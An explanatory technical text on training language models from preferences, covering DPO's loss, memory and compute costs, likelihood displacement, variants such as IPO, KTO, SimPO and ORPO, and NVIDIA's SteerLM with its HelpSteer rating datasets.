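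Training can fail badly without the weight. Rafailov and colleagues also trained models with unlikelihood training, which simply raises the log-probability of chosen responses and lowers that of rejected ones. For one Reddit post, the resulting model produced a "summary" that consisted mostly of the word "when", repeated dozens of times. Rafailov and colleagues attribute this to minimising a probability without any constraint. A log-probability has no lower limit, and unlikelihood training keeps pushing it down just as hard however low it gets.

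### The training loop

DPO needs a dataset of preference pairs and a model that has been through SFT. In the original recipe, the SFT model generates two responses to each prompt and people choose between them. Developers often prefer to reuse a public dataset, whose responses may come from a different model. If that model is not available, Rafailov and colleagues first run SFT on the chosen responses to bring the reference model closer to the text it has to score.

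One training step then goes as follows:

1. Load a batch of pairs and attach each response to its prompt, which gives two sequences per pair.
2. Run the policy on both sequences and add up the log-probabilities of the response tokens, leaving out the prompt.
3. Do the same with the reference model, without keeping the intermediate results that a gradient would need.
4. Compute the loss and average it over the batch.
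5. Pass the gradient back through the policy and update its weights.

The loss takes three lines of code:

```
policy_gap = policy_chosen - policy_rejected
reference_gap = reference_chosen - reference_rejected
loss = -logsigmoid(beta * (policy_gap - reference_gap)).mean()
```

In the worked example the two gaps are 10 and 6. The rest of the loop is ordinary supervised training, so software written for SFT needs few changes. According to *DPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's documentation for the DPO code in its TRL library, the user has to supply little more than a model and a dataset with a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response in each row. By default, the library uses the starting policy as the reference model and sets β to 0.1. During training it records the average implicit rewards and margin, and the share of pairs for which the chosen response has the higher implicit reward.

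DPO doesn't generate text during training because its loss is an average over a fixed dataset of responses. The policy only has to score each response, which takes one forward pass. The RLHF objective is instead an average over responses that the policy generates, so every change to the policy requires new ones. Someone still has to generate the responses in DPO's dataset, but they can do so once, before training, with ordinary inference software.

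DPO processes more text than SFT because each example contains two responses. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) notes that the model also processes the prompt twice, once for each response, unless developers write extra code to share that work.

### Storing the reference log-probabilities

The reference model and the dataset stay fixed during training, so the reference log-probabilities do too. A team can compute them once, store two numbers for each pair and remove the reference model from memory before training begins. For 64,000 pairs, these numbers take up about half a megabyte.

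*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* estimates that this reduces peak memory by 50%. That seems too high when training all of a model's weights, because a model in training needs far more memory than a frozen one of the same size. The estimate is more plausible when the weights take up most of the memory, as they can in LoRA training. But LoRA leaves the original weights frozen, so switching off the small matrices it adds gives the reference model without a second copy.

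The saving matters for big models. For the 70-billion-parameter model in *Tulu 3* (2024), the developers stored the log-probabilities in advance and ran the chosen and rejected responses through the policy separately, rather than joining them into one batch of twice the size as the usual implementation does. In a test on a Llama 3.1 model with eight H100 GPUs, the two changes lowered peak memory and left the training loss nearly the same.

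Storing the reference model's log-probabilities also fixes that model for the whole run. Some variants of DPO move the reference model towards the policy every few hundred steps, and Hugging Face's library does not allow this with stored log-probabilities. The library also does not allow teams to store them in advance for a dataset that it streams in during training, or when using the Liger kernel, one of its memory-saving options.

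Once the reference model is gone, the policy's own passes account for the remaining compute and memory use. The logits, the scores a model computes for every token in its vocabulary at every position, can take up most of the memory if the vocabulary is large. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) reduces the resources these passes need by processing only a random part of each response, estimating the implicit rewards from some of its tokens and sometimes passing the gradient through only one of the two responses. It reports training 1.4 times as fast, with slightly lower average accuracy.

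### The original experiments

Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO on three tasks in 2023, with models of up to 6 billion parameters.

The first task was to continue the opening words of a film review in a positive tone. The researchers used GPT-2 Large, which has fewer than a billion parameters, and took a sentiment classifier's score as the true reward. The SFT model generated four continuations for each of 25,000 openings. The classifier's scores determined which response was better in each of the six possible pairs, giving 150,000 pairs in total. Because the true reward was known, the researchers could directly measure how much reward each method gained for a given KL divergence from the reference model. Over 22 training runs with different settings, DPO gained more than PPO at every level of divergence, even when PPO used the true reward instead of a learned one.

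This is good evidence that DPO can optimise the RLHF objective at least as well as the PPO implementations of 2023. It is less informative about real human preferences, which lack the classifier's perfect consistency.

The second task was to summarise Reddit posts, using an existing dataset of human comparisons and GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. DPO and PPO started from the same SFT model. GPT-4 compared their summaries with ones written by people:

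| Test | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit posts, best temperature for each | 61% | 57% |
| News articles, temperature 0 | 36% | 26% |
| News articles, temperature 0.25 | 31% | 23% |

The temperature controls how randomly the model chooses tokens, and at 0 it always picks the most likely one. PPO's results got much worse at higher temperatures, while DPO's were more stable. The news articles were a test of whether the models could handle a kind of text they had not seen in preference training. DPO kept its lead there, although PPO had trained on additional Reddit posts without human labels.

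People also compared the two sets of summaries directly, and preferred DPO's in 58% of 272 judgements. The margin of error is about six percentage points, so DPO's lead is probably real but might be very small. GPT-4 preferred DPO in 54% of cases when its instructions asked for a concise summary, and in 47% when they did not mention conciseness. The paper's main results use the instructions that asked for conciseness, because they produced win rates closer to the human ones.

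In the third task, the model had to answer a single message from a user. The researchers trained Pythia-2.8B on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset, which has 170,000 dialogues. No SFT model existed for this data, so they trained one on the chosen responses. Of the methods efficient enough to use in practice, only DPO produced answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's chosen responses. It did about as well as generating 128 answers and keeping the one with the highest reward, which is far too slow for a real service.

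The dialogue experiment provides little evidence about PPO. Rafailov and colleagues did not train a PPO model for it, and the public one they tried did no better than the base Pythia-2.8B model with any prompt or temperature. They used best-of-128 as a rough substitute for PPO. Their case against PPO therefore rests on the sentiment and summarisation tasks, which used small models and little tuning of DPO. DPO has done less well in later comparisons with better-tuned PPO.

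### Zephyr-7B

DPO became popular after a team at Hugging Face used it to train a chat model that could compete with much larger ones. Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023), in *Zephyr*, started from Mistral 7B, an open base model, and used no human labels. For SFT, they filtered a set of 1.47 million dialogues written by GPT-3.5 down to about 200,000. For DPO, they used UltraFeedback, which has 64,000 prompts, each with four responses written by different models and scored by GPT-4. They used the highest-scoring response as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always picking the worst response would have made the task easier and the data less varied.

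Each experiment ran on 16 A100 GPUs with 80 GB of memory and typically took two to four hours, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. These totals don't include the work of writing and scoring more than 250,000 responses, which others had already done.

After DPO, Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Llama 2 Chat, a model ten times its size that Meta trained with RLHF. Llama 2 Chat scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, with 92.7% against Zephyr's 90.6%. Zephyr was much weaker than the best commercial models in mathematics and coding. These comparisons do not isolate the effect of DPO, because the base models and data were different. GPT-4 also rated Zephyr's training data and judged both benchmarks, and the researchers acknowledge that it tends to favour models trained on its output.

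A separate experiment by Tunstall and colleagues is more informative, because it kept the base model fixed and varied only the training:

| Training of Mistral 7B | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO without SFT | 4.76 | 30.8% |
| SFT | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| SFT, then SFT on the chosen responses | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Each stage ran for one epoch, a single pass through its data. Without SFT, the model never learned the format of a conversation and kept printing the markers that separate the speakers. Further SFT on the chosen responses made the model worse, while DPO on the same data improved its MT-Bench score, so the rejected responses evidently help. On AlpacaEval, however, one epoch of DPO added less than half a percentage point, which is within the margin of error.

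The final model was trained with DPO for three epochs. After the first, it started to overfit and soon ranked every training pair correctly. That would normally be a reason to stop, but its benchmark scores continued to rise. Longer DPO training helped only when the model had been through a single epoch of SFT, and it lowered the scores after more SFT.

In 2024, Shen and colleagues reproduced the recipe with NeMo-Aligner, using the same base model and datasets but quite different settings:

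| | Zephyr (2023) | NeMo-Aligner (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs of SFT | 1 | 3 |
| β | 0.1 | 0.0003 |
| Pairs per update | 32 | 512 |
| Highest learning rate in DPO | 5 × 10<sup>−7</sup> | 1 × 10<sup>−7</sup> |
| MT-Bench after SFT | 6.64 | 6.77 |
| MT-Bench after DPO | 7.34 | 7.60 |

DPO added 0.83 points in the reproduction and 0.70 in the original. The 0.13-point difference is small for this benchmark, on which Shen and colleagues treat a difference of 0.11 between two models as noise. The result confirms that a second team using different software could get the same kind of improvement. That team did not report the hardware or training time for this run.

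The two values of β differ by a factor of more than 300. At the smaller value, 0.0003, even a log-ratio difference of 100 gives a margin of only 0.03 and a weight of 0.49, so almost every pair counts equally throughout training and the loss barely moves from 0.693. The low learning rate and the limit of 300 updates, compared with about 6,000 for Zephyr, presumably kept the policy near the reference model.

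## Where DPO fails and what its variants cost

DPO has had problems because it trains on fixed pairs without a scorer and because its loss doesn't directly limit how the probability of any single response changes. To address these problems, researchers have proposed dozens of variants, some of which bring back parts of RLHF.

### Chosen responses can become less likely

The DPO loss depends only on the margin between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected responses, so it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose β is 0.1 and training has lowered the log-probability of the chosen response by 3 and that of the rejected response by 12, relative to the reference model. The implicit rewards are −0.3 and −1.2, so the margin is 0.9. The loss has dropped from 0.693 to 0.341, but the policy is now 20 times less likely to write the chosen response than it was at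 the start. Probabilities add up to 1, so responses outside the pair must have become more likely.

Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. They showed how severe it can be in a small experiment where a model agrees or disagrees with a statement in a single token. After a round of SFT, they trained the model with DPO on one statement and one pair of tokens, and repeated this for ten statements. When Llama-3-8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03 at its lowest point. This was fairly harmless, because variants such as a lower-case "yes" became more likely. But when OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens whose probability rose most.

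This happens because of how a model scores tokens. Each token has a vector, and its score is the inner product of that vector with the model's internal state. A DPO step moves the state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's. In a model with one-dimensional vectors, suppose "Yes" is at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never", a stronger no, at −1.5. If "No" is chosen and "Never" rejected, the difference is +0.5, which points towards "Yes". A step of that size adds 0.5 to the score of "Yes" and takes 0.5 from "No" and 0.75 from "Never". The loss falls because the gap between "No" and "Never" widens, but only the score of "Yes" rises.

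Longer chosen responses can also lose probability if the model represents them and the rejected responses similarly. Razin and colleagues derived a similarity score, CHES, from the sums of the model's internal states over each response, and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback. Chosen responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores and became more likely in the groups with the lowest scores. The number of edits separating the two texts did not predict these changes. *Stable Preference Optimization* (2025) also proves that the chosen response can lose probability when the two responses are similar.

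Training on one preference pair can also affect the responses in others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports an experiment in which one DPO step on a single pair moved both responses in the intended directions but also made other responses similar in meaning to the chosen one more likely. In a large dataset, lowering the probability of one prompt's rejected response could presumably also lower the probability of similar chosen responses for other prompts. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) reports that the lost probability moves to responses unlike those in the data.

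Displacement is often harmless in general chat training, where models such as Zephyr improved with DPO. But it did serious damage when Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two chat models to refuse unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses per request, and an automatic judge marked refusals as better. Both models already refused most of the time, so more than 70% of the pairs consisted of two refusals. DPO reduced the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

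Adding an SFT term for the chosen response to the loss prevented the fall in refusal rates. This takes almost no extra computation, because DPO already calculates the chosen response's log-probability, but it adds a weight to tune. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores raised refusal rates further. Computing the scores takes one forward pass over the data. The larger drawback is having to discard most of the pairs, since refusal rates fell again when the researchers kept more than 15% of them.

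Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, instead replaced the KL divergence in DPO's derivation. In their loss, SquaredPO, the effective β of a response grows as the response becomes less likely. If the chosen response stays where it is, the rejected one has to fall by only about 1.7 to produce a margin of 0.9, compared with 9 in DPO. The loss needs no extra model or hyperparameter (a setting that developers choose before training). The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and GPT-4 compared its summaries with those of the starting model:

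| Epochs of training | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

Of the chosen responses that became less likely in DPO's first epoch, 99.63% kept becoming less likely in each of the next three, compared with 4.21% for SquaredPO. But SquaredPO hardly improved on the starting model either, and DPO did at least as well when training stopped after one epoch. Stopping early takes the least compute of any remedy, but the best stopping point varies, since Zephyr's benchmark scores rose over three epochs. The main SquaredPO results come from one model and one dataset, with LoRA training.

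### Online and iterative DPO

The KL penalty in the RLHF objective applies to every response the policy might generate. Pipano and colleagues prove that the DPO loss also follows from a weaker objective, whose penalty applies only to responses in the dataset. Minimising the loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy stays close to the reference model on other text. As training continues, the policy's own answers, which nobody has judged, may look less and less like those in the dataset.

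Iterative DPO replaces the data from time to time:

1. The current policy writes several responses to each prompt.
2. A reward model, another language model or people score them.
3. The best and worst responses to each prompt form a new pair.
4. DPO trains the policy on the new pairs, and the cycle starts again.

Online DPO does this for every batch instead of once per round. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the developers of Qwen2 had the current policy write the responses and a reward model pick the best and worst. In the paper's own experiment, a 7-billion-parameter translation model wrote 32 versions of each sentence. The researchers paired the best version with the worst, and also paired two versions of nearly equal quality. Adding the near-ties to the training data made translations worse at almost every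 distance from the reference model. It therefore makes sense to train on the extremes, but this leaves most of the generated text unused.

Online and iterative DPO both need a generation engine and a scorer again. Online DPO needs three of PPO's four models throughout training (all but the critic), and has to send new weights to the generation engine after each update. Iterative DPO is easier to run because generation, scoring and training can take turns on the same GPUs, but it still has to generate a lot of text. Five responses to each of UltraFeedback's 64,000 prompts make 320,000 responses per round, as many as NVIDIA's PPO setup would generate in 2,500 steps.

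Li (2026) measured the compute needed to generate responses during training with a version of GRPO in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* The experiment used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model. GRPO took about six times as long as SFT and used two GPUs instead of one, so it needed about twelve times as many GPU-hours. It solved 58.0% of the test problems, compared with 54.4% for SFT and 49.1% for DPO on pairs generated beforehand. With a 0.5-billion-parameter model, GRPO used 46 times as much compute as the offline methods and did slightly worse than the best of them (32.5% against 34.5%), probably because a model that small rarely finds correct solutions to learn from. Online DPO should need similar compute for generation, but its accuracy could differ because it learns from pairs.

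New responses don't necessarily prevent displacement. The refusal experiment used responses from the models it trained, and two responses from the same model are often similar.

### Length bias

A response's log-probability is a sum over its tokens, so small changes add up in long responses. Raising the log-probability of every token by 0.01 adds 4 to a 400-token response but only 0.4 to a 40-token one. If the chosen responses are mostly the longer ones, which is likely when the judge favours length, DPO can widen many margins at once by making long answers more likely in general.

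The usual remedy is to divide each log-ratio by the number of tokens. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) used this version for eight models, with β at 5 for all but one. For a 300-token response, a β of 5 has the same effect as 0.017 in the original loss. The paper calls the original DPO loss "inherently length-normalized", but the original formula doesn't divide by length. Length normalisation adds no computation, though β needs tuning again. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) notes that length normalisation is common in DPO-like methods even where it isn't mentioned, which makes published results harder to compare.

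### IPO and near-certain preferences

If a fraction p of people prefer the chosen response, the best policy multiplies the reference model's ratio between the two probabilities by

$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With β at 0.1, this factor is about 58 when p is 60% and about 10<sup>20</sup> when p is 99%. When p is 100%, the factor is infinite for any β, so the KL penalty no longer constrains the policy. The loss treats a pair with a single label as if p were 100%.

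Identity Preference Optimization (IPO), from 2024, gives the policy a finite target:

$$L_{\mathrm{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With β at 0.1, IPO's target for the difference between the two log-ratios is 5. In the displacement example the difference is 9, so IPO would narrow it, whereas DPO would keep widening it. IPO uses the same models and forward passes as DPO, so it needs the same compute. It doesn't prevent displacement, because the difference is also 5, and the loss zero, when the log-probability of the preferred response falls by 3 and that of the rejected response falls by 8. Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO as well.

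### KTO, SimPO and ORPO

Three other variants from 2024 need less than DPO does. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) changes the data format, and Simple Preference Optimization (SimPO) and Odds Ratio Preference Optimization (ORPO) remove the reference model. The table is based on *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) and, for KTO's settings, *SynPO* (2025).

| Method | Data | Reference model | Separate SFT stage | Settings besides the learning rate |
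|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | pairs | yes | yes | β |
| IPO | pairs | yes | yes | β |
| KTO | single responses, marked good or bad | yes | yes | β and two weights |
| SimPO | pairs | no | yes | β and a margin γ |
| ORPO | pairs | no | no | a weight λ |

KTO is named after Kahneman and Tversky, psychologists who found that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. Its training objective gives good and bad responses separate weights. KTO simplifies data collection because a company can use the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings its users already leave, without asking anyone to compare two answers.

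SimPO uses the average log-probability per token as its implicit reward:

$$L_{\mathrm{SimPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \gamma\right)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in a response, and γ is the margin by which the chosen response should outscore the rejected one. SimPO has no reference model, so it needs two fewer forward passes per pair than DPO. A backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as a forward pass, so this saves roughly a quarter of DPO's computation in a single epoch. It saves little memory compared with DPO that uses stored reference log-probabilities. Najafi and Fyshe (2025) point out in *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* that, without a reference model, SimPO has to rely on β and γ to limit how far the policy drifts.

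ORPO starts from the base model and adds a preference term to the SFT loss, so one training run does the work of two. The preference term compares the odds of the two responses, p/(1 − p), where p is a response's probability averaged over its tokens. ORPO could therefore save more than SimPO, but the single run turns out to be a poor bargain. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trained Llama 3.1 8B both ways on UltraFeedback:

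| Training | AlpacaEval, corrected for length | Arena Hard |
|---|---|---|
| ORPO in one run | 14.8% | 8.4% |
| SFT, then ORPO with its SFT term | 13.4% | 7.7% |
| SFT, then ORPO's preference term alone | 24.1% | 15.3% |
| SFT, then DPO | 23.4% | 17.5% |

The SFT term that protected the refusal rates clearly held ORPO back here. Skipping the SFT stage also doesn't reduce the work much, because a small one is enough. In another test by Gorbatovski and colleagues, every method reached at least 95% of its full score after SFT on about 20,000 dialogues, roughly a tenth of the total.

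### Which variants keep their advantage

Papers that introduce a variant usually report that it beats DPO, but the new method may have been tuned more carefully. To remove this advantage, Gorbatovski and colleagues tried at least six values of β and four learning rates for each of eight methods. They also gave ORPO a β and a separate SFT stage. DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO each won 90% to 92% of comparisons with the dataset's summaries on the easiest task, summarising Reddit posts with a 3-billion-parameter model. The table shows their Arena Hard results for the 8-billion-parameter model next to the GSM8K results that Li got with default settings.

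| Method | Arena Hard, Llama 3.1 8B, tuned | GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 1.5B, defaults | GSM8K, Qwen 2.5 7B, defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 2.6% | 54.4% | 76.4% |
| DPO | 19.0% | 49.1% | 83.9% |
| IPO | 19.1% | 52.2% | 81.4% |
| KTO | – | 51.2% | 80.2% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 38.7% | 85.8% |
| ORPO | 20.9% | – | – |

On Arena Hard, SimPO and ORPO scored slightly higher than DPO, but the margins of error are about two points either way and the intervals overlap. The paper's introduction says that all methods did about as well as DPO or worse, which slightly understates these two results. The gap is clearer between the four methods that compare chosen responses with rejected ones and four others that make chosen responses more likely and rejected ones less likely without comparing them. The second group scored between 13.5% and 17.3%. With Mistral 7B, every method in the first group again beat every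 method in the second. SimPO was best on Arena Hard and IPO on length-corrected AlpacaEval.

Li also ran 20 DPO-style losses, five times each, on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. None was significantly better than DPO once Li corrected for the number of comparisons. ORPO came closest, with 53.9% against 49.8% for DPO. That lead would have been significant if Li had compared only those two methods, so the result doesn't rule out a real gain of a few points.

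SimPO was the only loss that did significantly worse, but its settings may explain this. With β at 0.1 and γ at 0.5, a pair reaches the target margin only if the average log-probability per token is 5 higher for the chosen response, which makes its tokens about 150 times as likely on average. Hardly any pair will reach that margin, so every pair keeps nearly the same weight throughout training, much as in the unlikelihood training that produced strings of "when" in 2023.

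The same settings gave the best result at 7 billion parameters. Li trained that model with LoRA, and a software bug made repeated runs identical, so each score reflects only one run. With 1,319 test problems, SimPO's two-point lead over DPO could easily be chance. Its 9.4-point lead over SFT comes mostly from answer format. When Li extracted the answers with a looser rule, SimPO's score fell by 4.9 points and SFT's rose by 3.9, leaving a gap of 0.6.

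Tuning can easily use more compute than a variant saves. Testing six values of β with four learning rates takes 24 training runs, or about 770 to 1,540 GPU-hours at the 32 to 64 GPU-hours of a typical Zephyr experiment. For SimPO, also testing three values of γ would triple that total. *Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (2026) describes such tuning as unavoidable and often expensive, and *SimPER* (2025) proposes a loss without hyperparameters to avoid it. A team with enough compute for only a few runs will probably gain more by tuning DPO's learning rate and β than by trying several losses at their default settings.

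## How SteerLM works

SteerLM learns from single responses with scores attached, whereas DPO and its variants learn from the difference between two responses. It uses the plain SFT loss throughout. During training, each response's scores come before the response in the text, so the policy learns what responses with different scores look like. A user can then ask for high scores, or for a particular mix, such as a correct but brief answer.

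Dong and colleagues at NVIDIA developed SteerLM in 2023 to be simpler to run than PPO and to let users adjust a finished model. RLHF usually combines qualities such as helpfulness, humour and safety into a single reward before training, so users can't change the balance afterwards.

### The four steps

1. **Train the scorer.** People rate responses on several attributes, and the attribute prediction model learns to predict the ratings.
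2. **Label the data.** The scorer rates a large set of responses, including many that no person has rated.
3. **Attribute-conditioned SFT.** The policy learns to reproduce each response, given the prompt and the response's scores.
4. **Bootstrapping (optional).** The new policy writes more responses, the scorer rates them, and the policy trains on them.

The human ratings in the original experiments came from Open Assistant, a public dataset of 48,800 conversations by volunteers. Dong and colleagues used seven of its attributes (quality, helpfulness, creativity, humour, toxicity, violence and inappropriateness) and converted the ratings to whole numbers from 0 to 9. NVIDIA's later versions use a scale from 0 to 4.

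The original scorer is itself a language model that writes the scores as text. If a stands for the scores, the scorer and the policy have these losses:

$$L_{\text{scorer}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log P(a \mid x, y)\big], \qquad L_{\text{policy}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(y \mid x, a)\big]$$

SteerLM trains the scorer to predict scores from a response, and the policy to predict a response from scores. Both use ordinary SFT, so the same software can train both, and LoRA can reduce the memory for both.

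Unlike using human ratings directly, labelling with a scorer can cover data without ratings, such as the 348,600 conversations in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. It also evens out differences between strict and lenient raters, because the scorer applies one standard to everything.

In the bootstrapping step, Dong and colleagues took every combination of scores in their data that included the highest quality score, 9, and prompted the policy to generate responses with those scores. They then trained the policy on its responses, labelled with the scores the scorer gave them. If a response intended to have quality 9 got a 6 from the scorer, the policy trained on it as a 6, which made it a correctly labelled example of a mediocre response.

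### A training example

Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *HelpSteer*, collected a dataset of ratings specifically for SteerLM. Their instructions to raters include a short passage about blue light, which the model has to summarise in two sentences, and several rated answers. In SteerLM's format, one of the good answers would look like this:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Prompt | the passage, followed by the request for a two-sentence summary |
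| Attribute string | `helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:3,verbosity:2` |
| Response | two sentences that mention the risk of eye damage and explain why screens emit so much blue light |

The policy receives all three parts in this order, but the loss covers only the response tokens. Another answer just copies the first sentence of the passage. Its string would be `helpfulness:0,correctness:1,coherence:4,complexity:1,verbosity:1`, because the sentence is perfectly clear but doesn't summarise anything.

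When someone uses the finished model, the string contains the scores they want. For a simpler and shorter summary, they could change it to:

`helpfulness:4,correctness:4,coherence:4,complexity:1,verbosity:0`

This requires no further training and adds only a few tokens to the prompt. A developer would normally set a default string and could let users change only part of it. Dong and colleagues suggest this restriction as a safeguard, since a SteerLM model with a toxicity attribute can also be set to produce toxic text.

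### Why low-scoring responses are useful

Ordinary SFT on the copied sentence would teach the model to copy sentences. Attribute-conditioned SFT teaches it to do this after a string containing `helpfulness:0`, which users have little reason to write. NVIDIA's documentation describes SteerLM as sorting possible responses into labelled categories, whereas RLHF reinforces good behaviour.

The policy also needs the bad examples to learn how a response scored 4 for helpfulness differs from one scored 0. If every response in the data had the top score, the helpfulness part of the string would always be the same. The policy could ignore it, and training would amount to SFT on good responses.

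Dong and colleagues tested this by adding one component at a time to their 43-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 graded the answers, and the table shows each version's total score as a percentage of ChatGPT 3.5's.

| Training | Score relative to ChatGPT 3.5 |
|---|---|
| SFT on all Open Assistant conversations, no attribute strings | 79.7% |
| with strings from the human ratings | 96.2% |
| with only the 3,400 examples of the highest quality | 98.1% |
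| with strings from the scorer | 102.7% |
| with Anthropic's data and 910 examples about the model's identity | 103.7% |
| with bootstrapping | 104.2% |

The first two versions trained on the same responses, so the strings alone added 16.5 points. This is strong evidence that they make data of mixed quality much more useful. But training on only the best 3,400 examples did slightly better than training on everything with human labels. Noise in the human ratings may explain this, since using the scorer's labels added a further 4.6 points. The experiment didn't compare keeping the low-scoring responses with removing them under the scorer's labels, so it doesn't establish that keeping them is better.

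### Results in 2023

The 43-billion-parameter model had the highest score in the comparison. A SteerLM version of Llama 2 13B scored 102.6%, just above the 102.4% of Guanaco 65B, a much larger model trained on only the best Open Assistant responses. Twelve volunteers also ranked answers from the largest SteerLM model, ChatGPT 3.5 and Guanaco without knowing which model wrote each one. Their ratings imply that people would prefer SteerLM to ChatGPT 3.5 in 59% of comparisons, but the confidence intervals for all three models overlap.

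SteerLM's answers were also the longest, averaging 1,906 characters against 1,193 for ChatGPT 3.5, and GPT-4 tends to favour longer answers. The other models also differed in base model and data, so the results show that SteerLM can produce a competitive chat model but are weak evidence of how it compares with PPO.

The HelpSteer dataset provides a cleaner test of SteerLM's attribute strings. Wang and colleagues thought creativity and humour were poor indicators of an answer's quality, so they chose helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity instead. A 43-billion-parameter model wrote four responses to each of 10,459 prompts. About 200 people in the United States rated the responses, and 37,120 remained after quality checks. Helpfulness had a correlation of 0.85 with correctness and 0.63 with coherence, but only about 0.25 with complexity and with verbosity.

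The policy was Llama 2 70B and the scorer Llama 2 13B. A 70-billion-parameter scorer brought little benefit in early tests and needed far more computation. The researchers trained each model for 800 steps of 128 examples, nearly two passes through the data. To simplify the recipe, they had the scorer output a number for each attribute instead of text, which worked better, and left out bootstrapping because it gained very little.

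The policy trained only on Open Assistant conversations. HelpSteer's ratings reached it indirectly, through the scorer that labelled those conversations. Wang and colleagues compared it with an SFT model that learned from the same conversations without strings:

| Training of Llama 2 70B | MT-Bench | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|
| SFT, no strings | 6.29 | 604 |
| Strings with Open Assistant's attributes only | 6.90 | 825 |
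| Strings with HelpSteer's attributes only | 7.36 | 1,022 |
| Strings with both | 7.54 | 1,193 |

Removing a single HelpSteer attribute from the full string lowered the score to between 6.92 and 7.17, with the largest drop for correctness. Some of SteerLM's gain over SFT could come from length, because its answers were twice as long as SFT's. Length can't explain all of it, though, because Llama 2 Chat's answers were even longer but scored only 6.86, and people preferred SteerLM's answers to Llama 2 Chat's in 57.5% of comparisons.

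### The labelling behind HelpSteer2

SteerLM needs absolute scores, because `helpfulness:4` has to mean the same thing for every prompt. A reward model trained on preference pairs doesn't provide them, because its loss depends only on differences between rewards for the same prompt. A response that gets a reward of 4 on one prompt may therefore be worse than a response that gets a 2 on another.

Dong and colleagues estimate that ratings cost about a tenth as much to collect as comparisons, but they count every pair in a ranking as a separate annotation. Counting this way probably overstates the saving, since OpenAI's labellers ranked several responses at once. People also find it hard to apply an absolute scale consistently, and correcting for this takes a lot of work.

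Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, describe how much. Over 95% of their prompts came from conversations that ChatGPT users had shared. They kept only the users' messages and collected two new responses to each prompt from different sources, mostly NVIDIA's own models. About 1,000 people in the United States took part in the labelling, which worked as follows:

- At least three people rated each response from 0 to 4 on the same five attributes as in HelpSteer.
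- If their helpfulness ratings differed by more than 2 points, two more people rated the response. The average was 3.41 raters per response, so about one in five must have needed the extra two.
- Raters scored the two responses to a prompt one after the other, which helped them to use the scale consistently. It also brought back some of the comparison that absolute ratings were supposed to avoid.
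- Only the three ratings that agreed best counted.
- At least two people reviewed each annotation, and the vendor removed the work of raters who often disagreed with others.
- Finally, the researchers dropped about 10% of the samples because the remaining helpfulness ratings still differed by more than 2 points.

The finished dataset has 21,362 rated responses to 10,681 prompts. It excludes about half of the annotations collected, so a budget based on the final number of ratings would be far too low.

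Agreement between raters improved considerably. The table gives Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, in a version that counts large disagreements more heavily:

| Attribute | First ratings | After better guidelines and checks | Final dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Correctness | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Coherence | 0.17 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
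| Complexity | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| Verbosity | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.55 |

Agreement improved partly because the researchers removed the ratings that disagreed, so a new group of raters would probably agree less than the final column shows. Agreement is much lower on complexity and verbosity, two attributes users are likely to want to adjust.

A scorer trained on HelpSteer2 picked the better of two responses 88.8% of the time on RewardBench, a test of reward models. A scorer with the same 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 base model, but trained on the larger HelpSteer dataset, did so 66.1% of the time. Stronger models wrote the responses in HelpSteer2, which may account for some of the difference.

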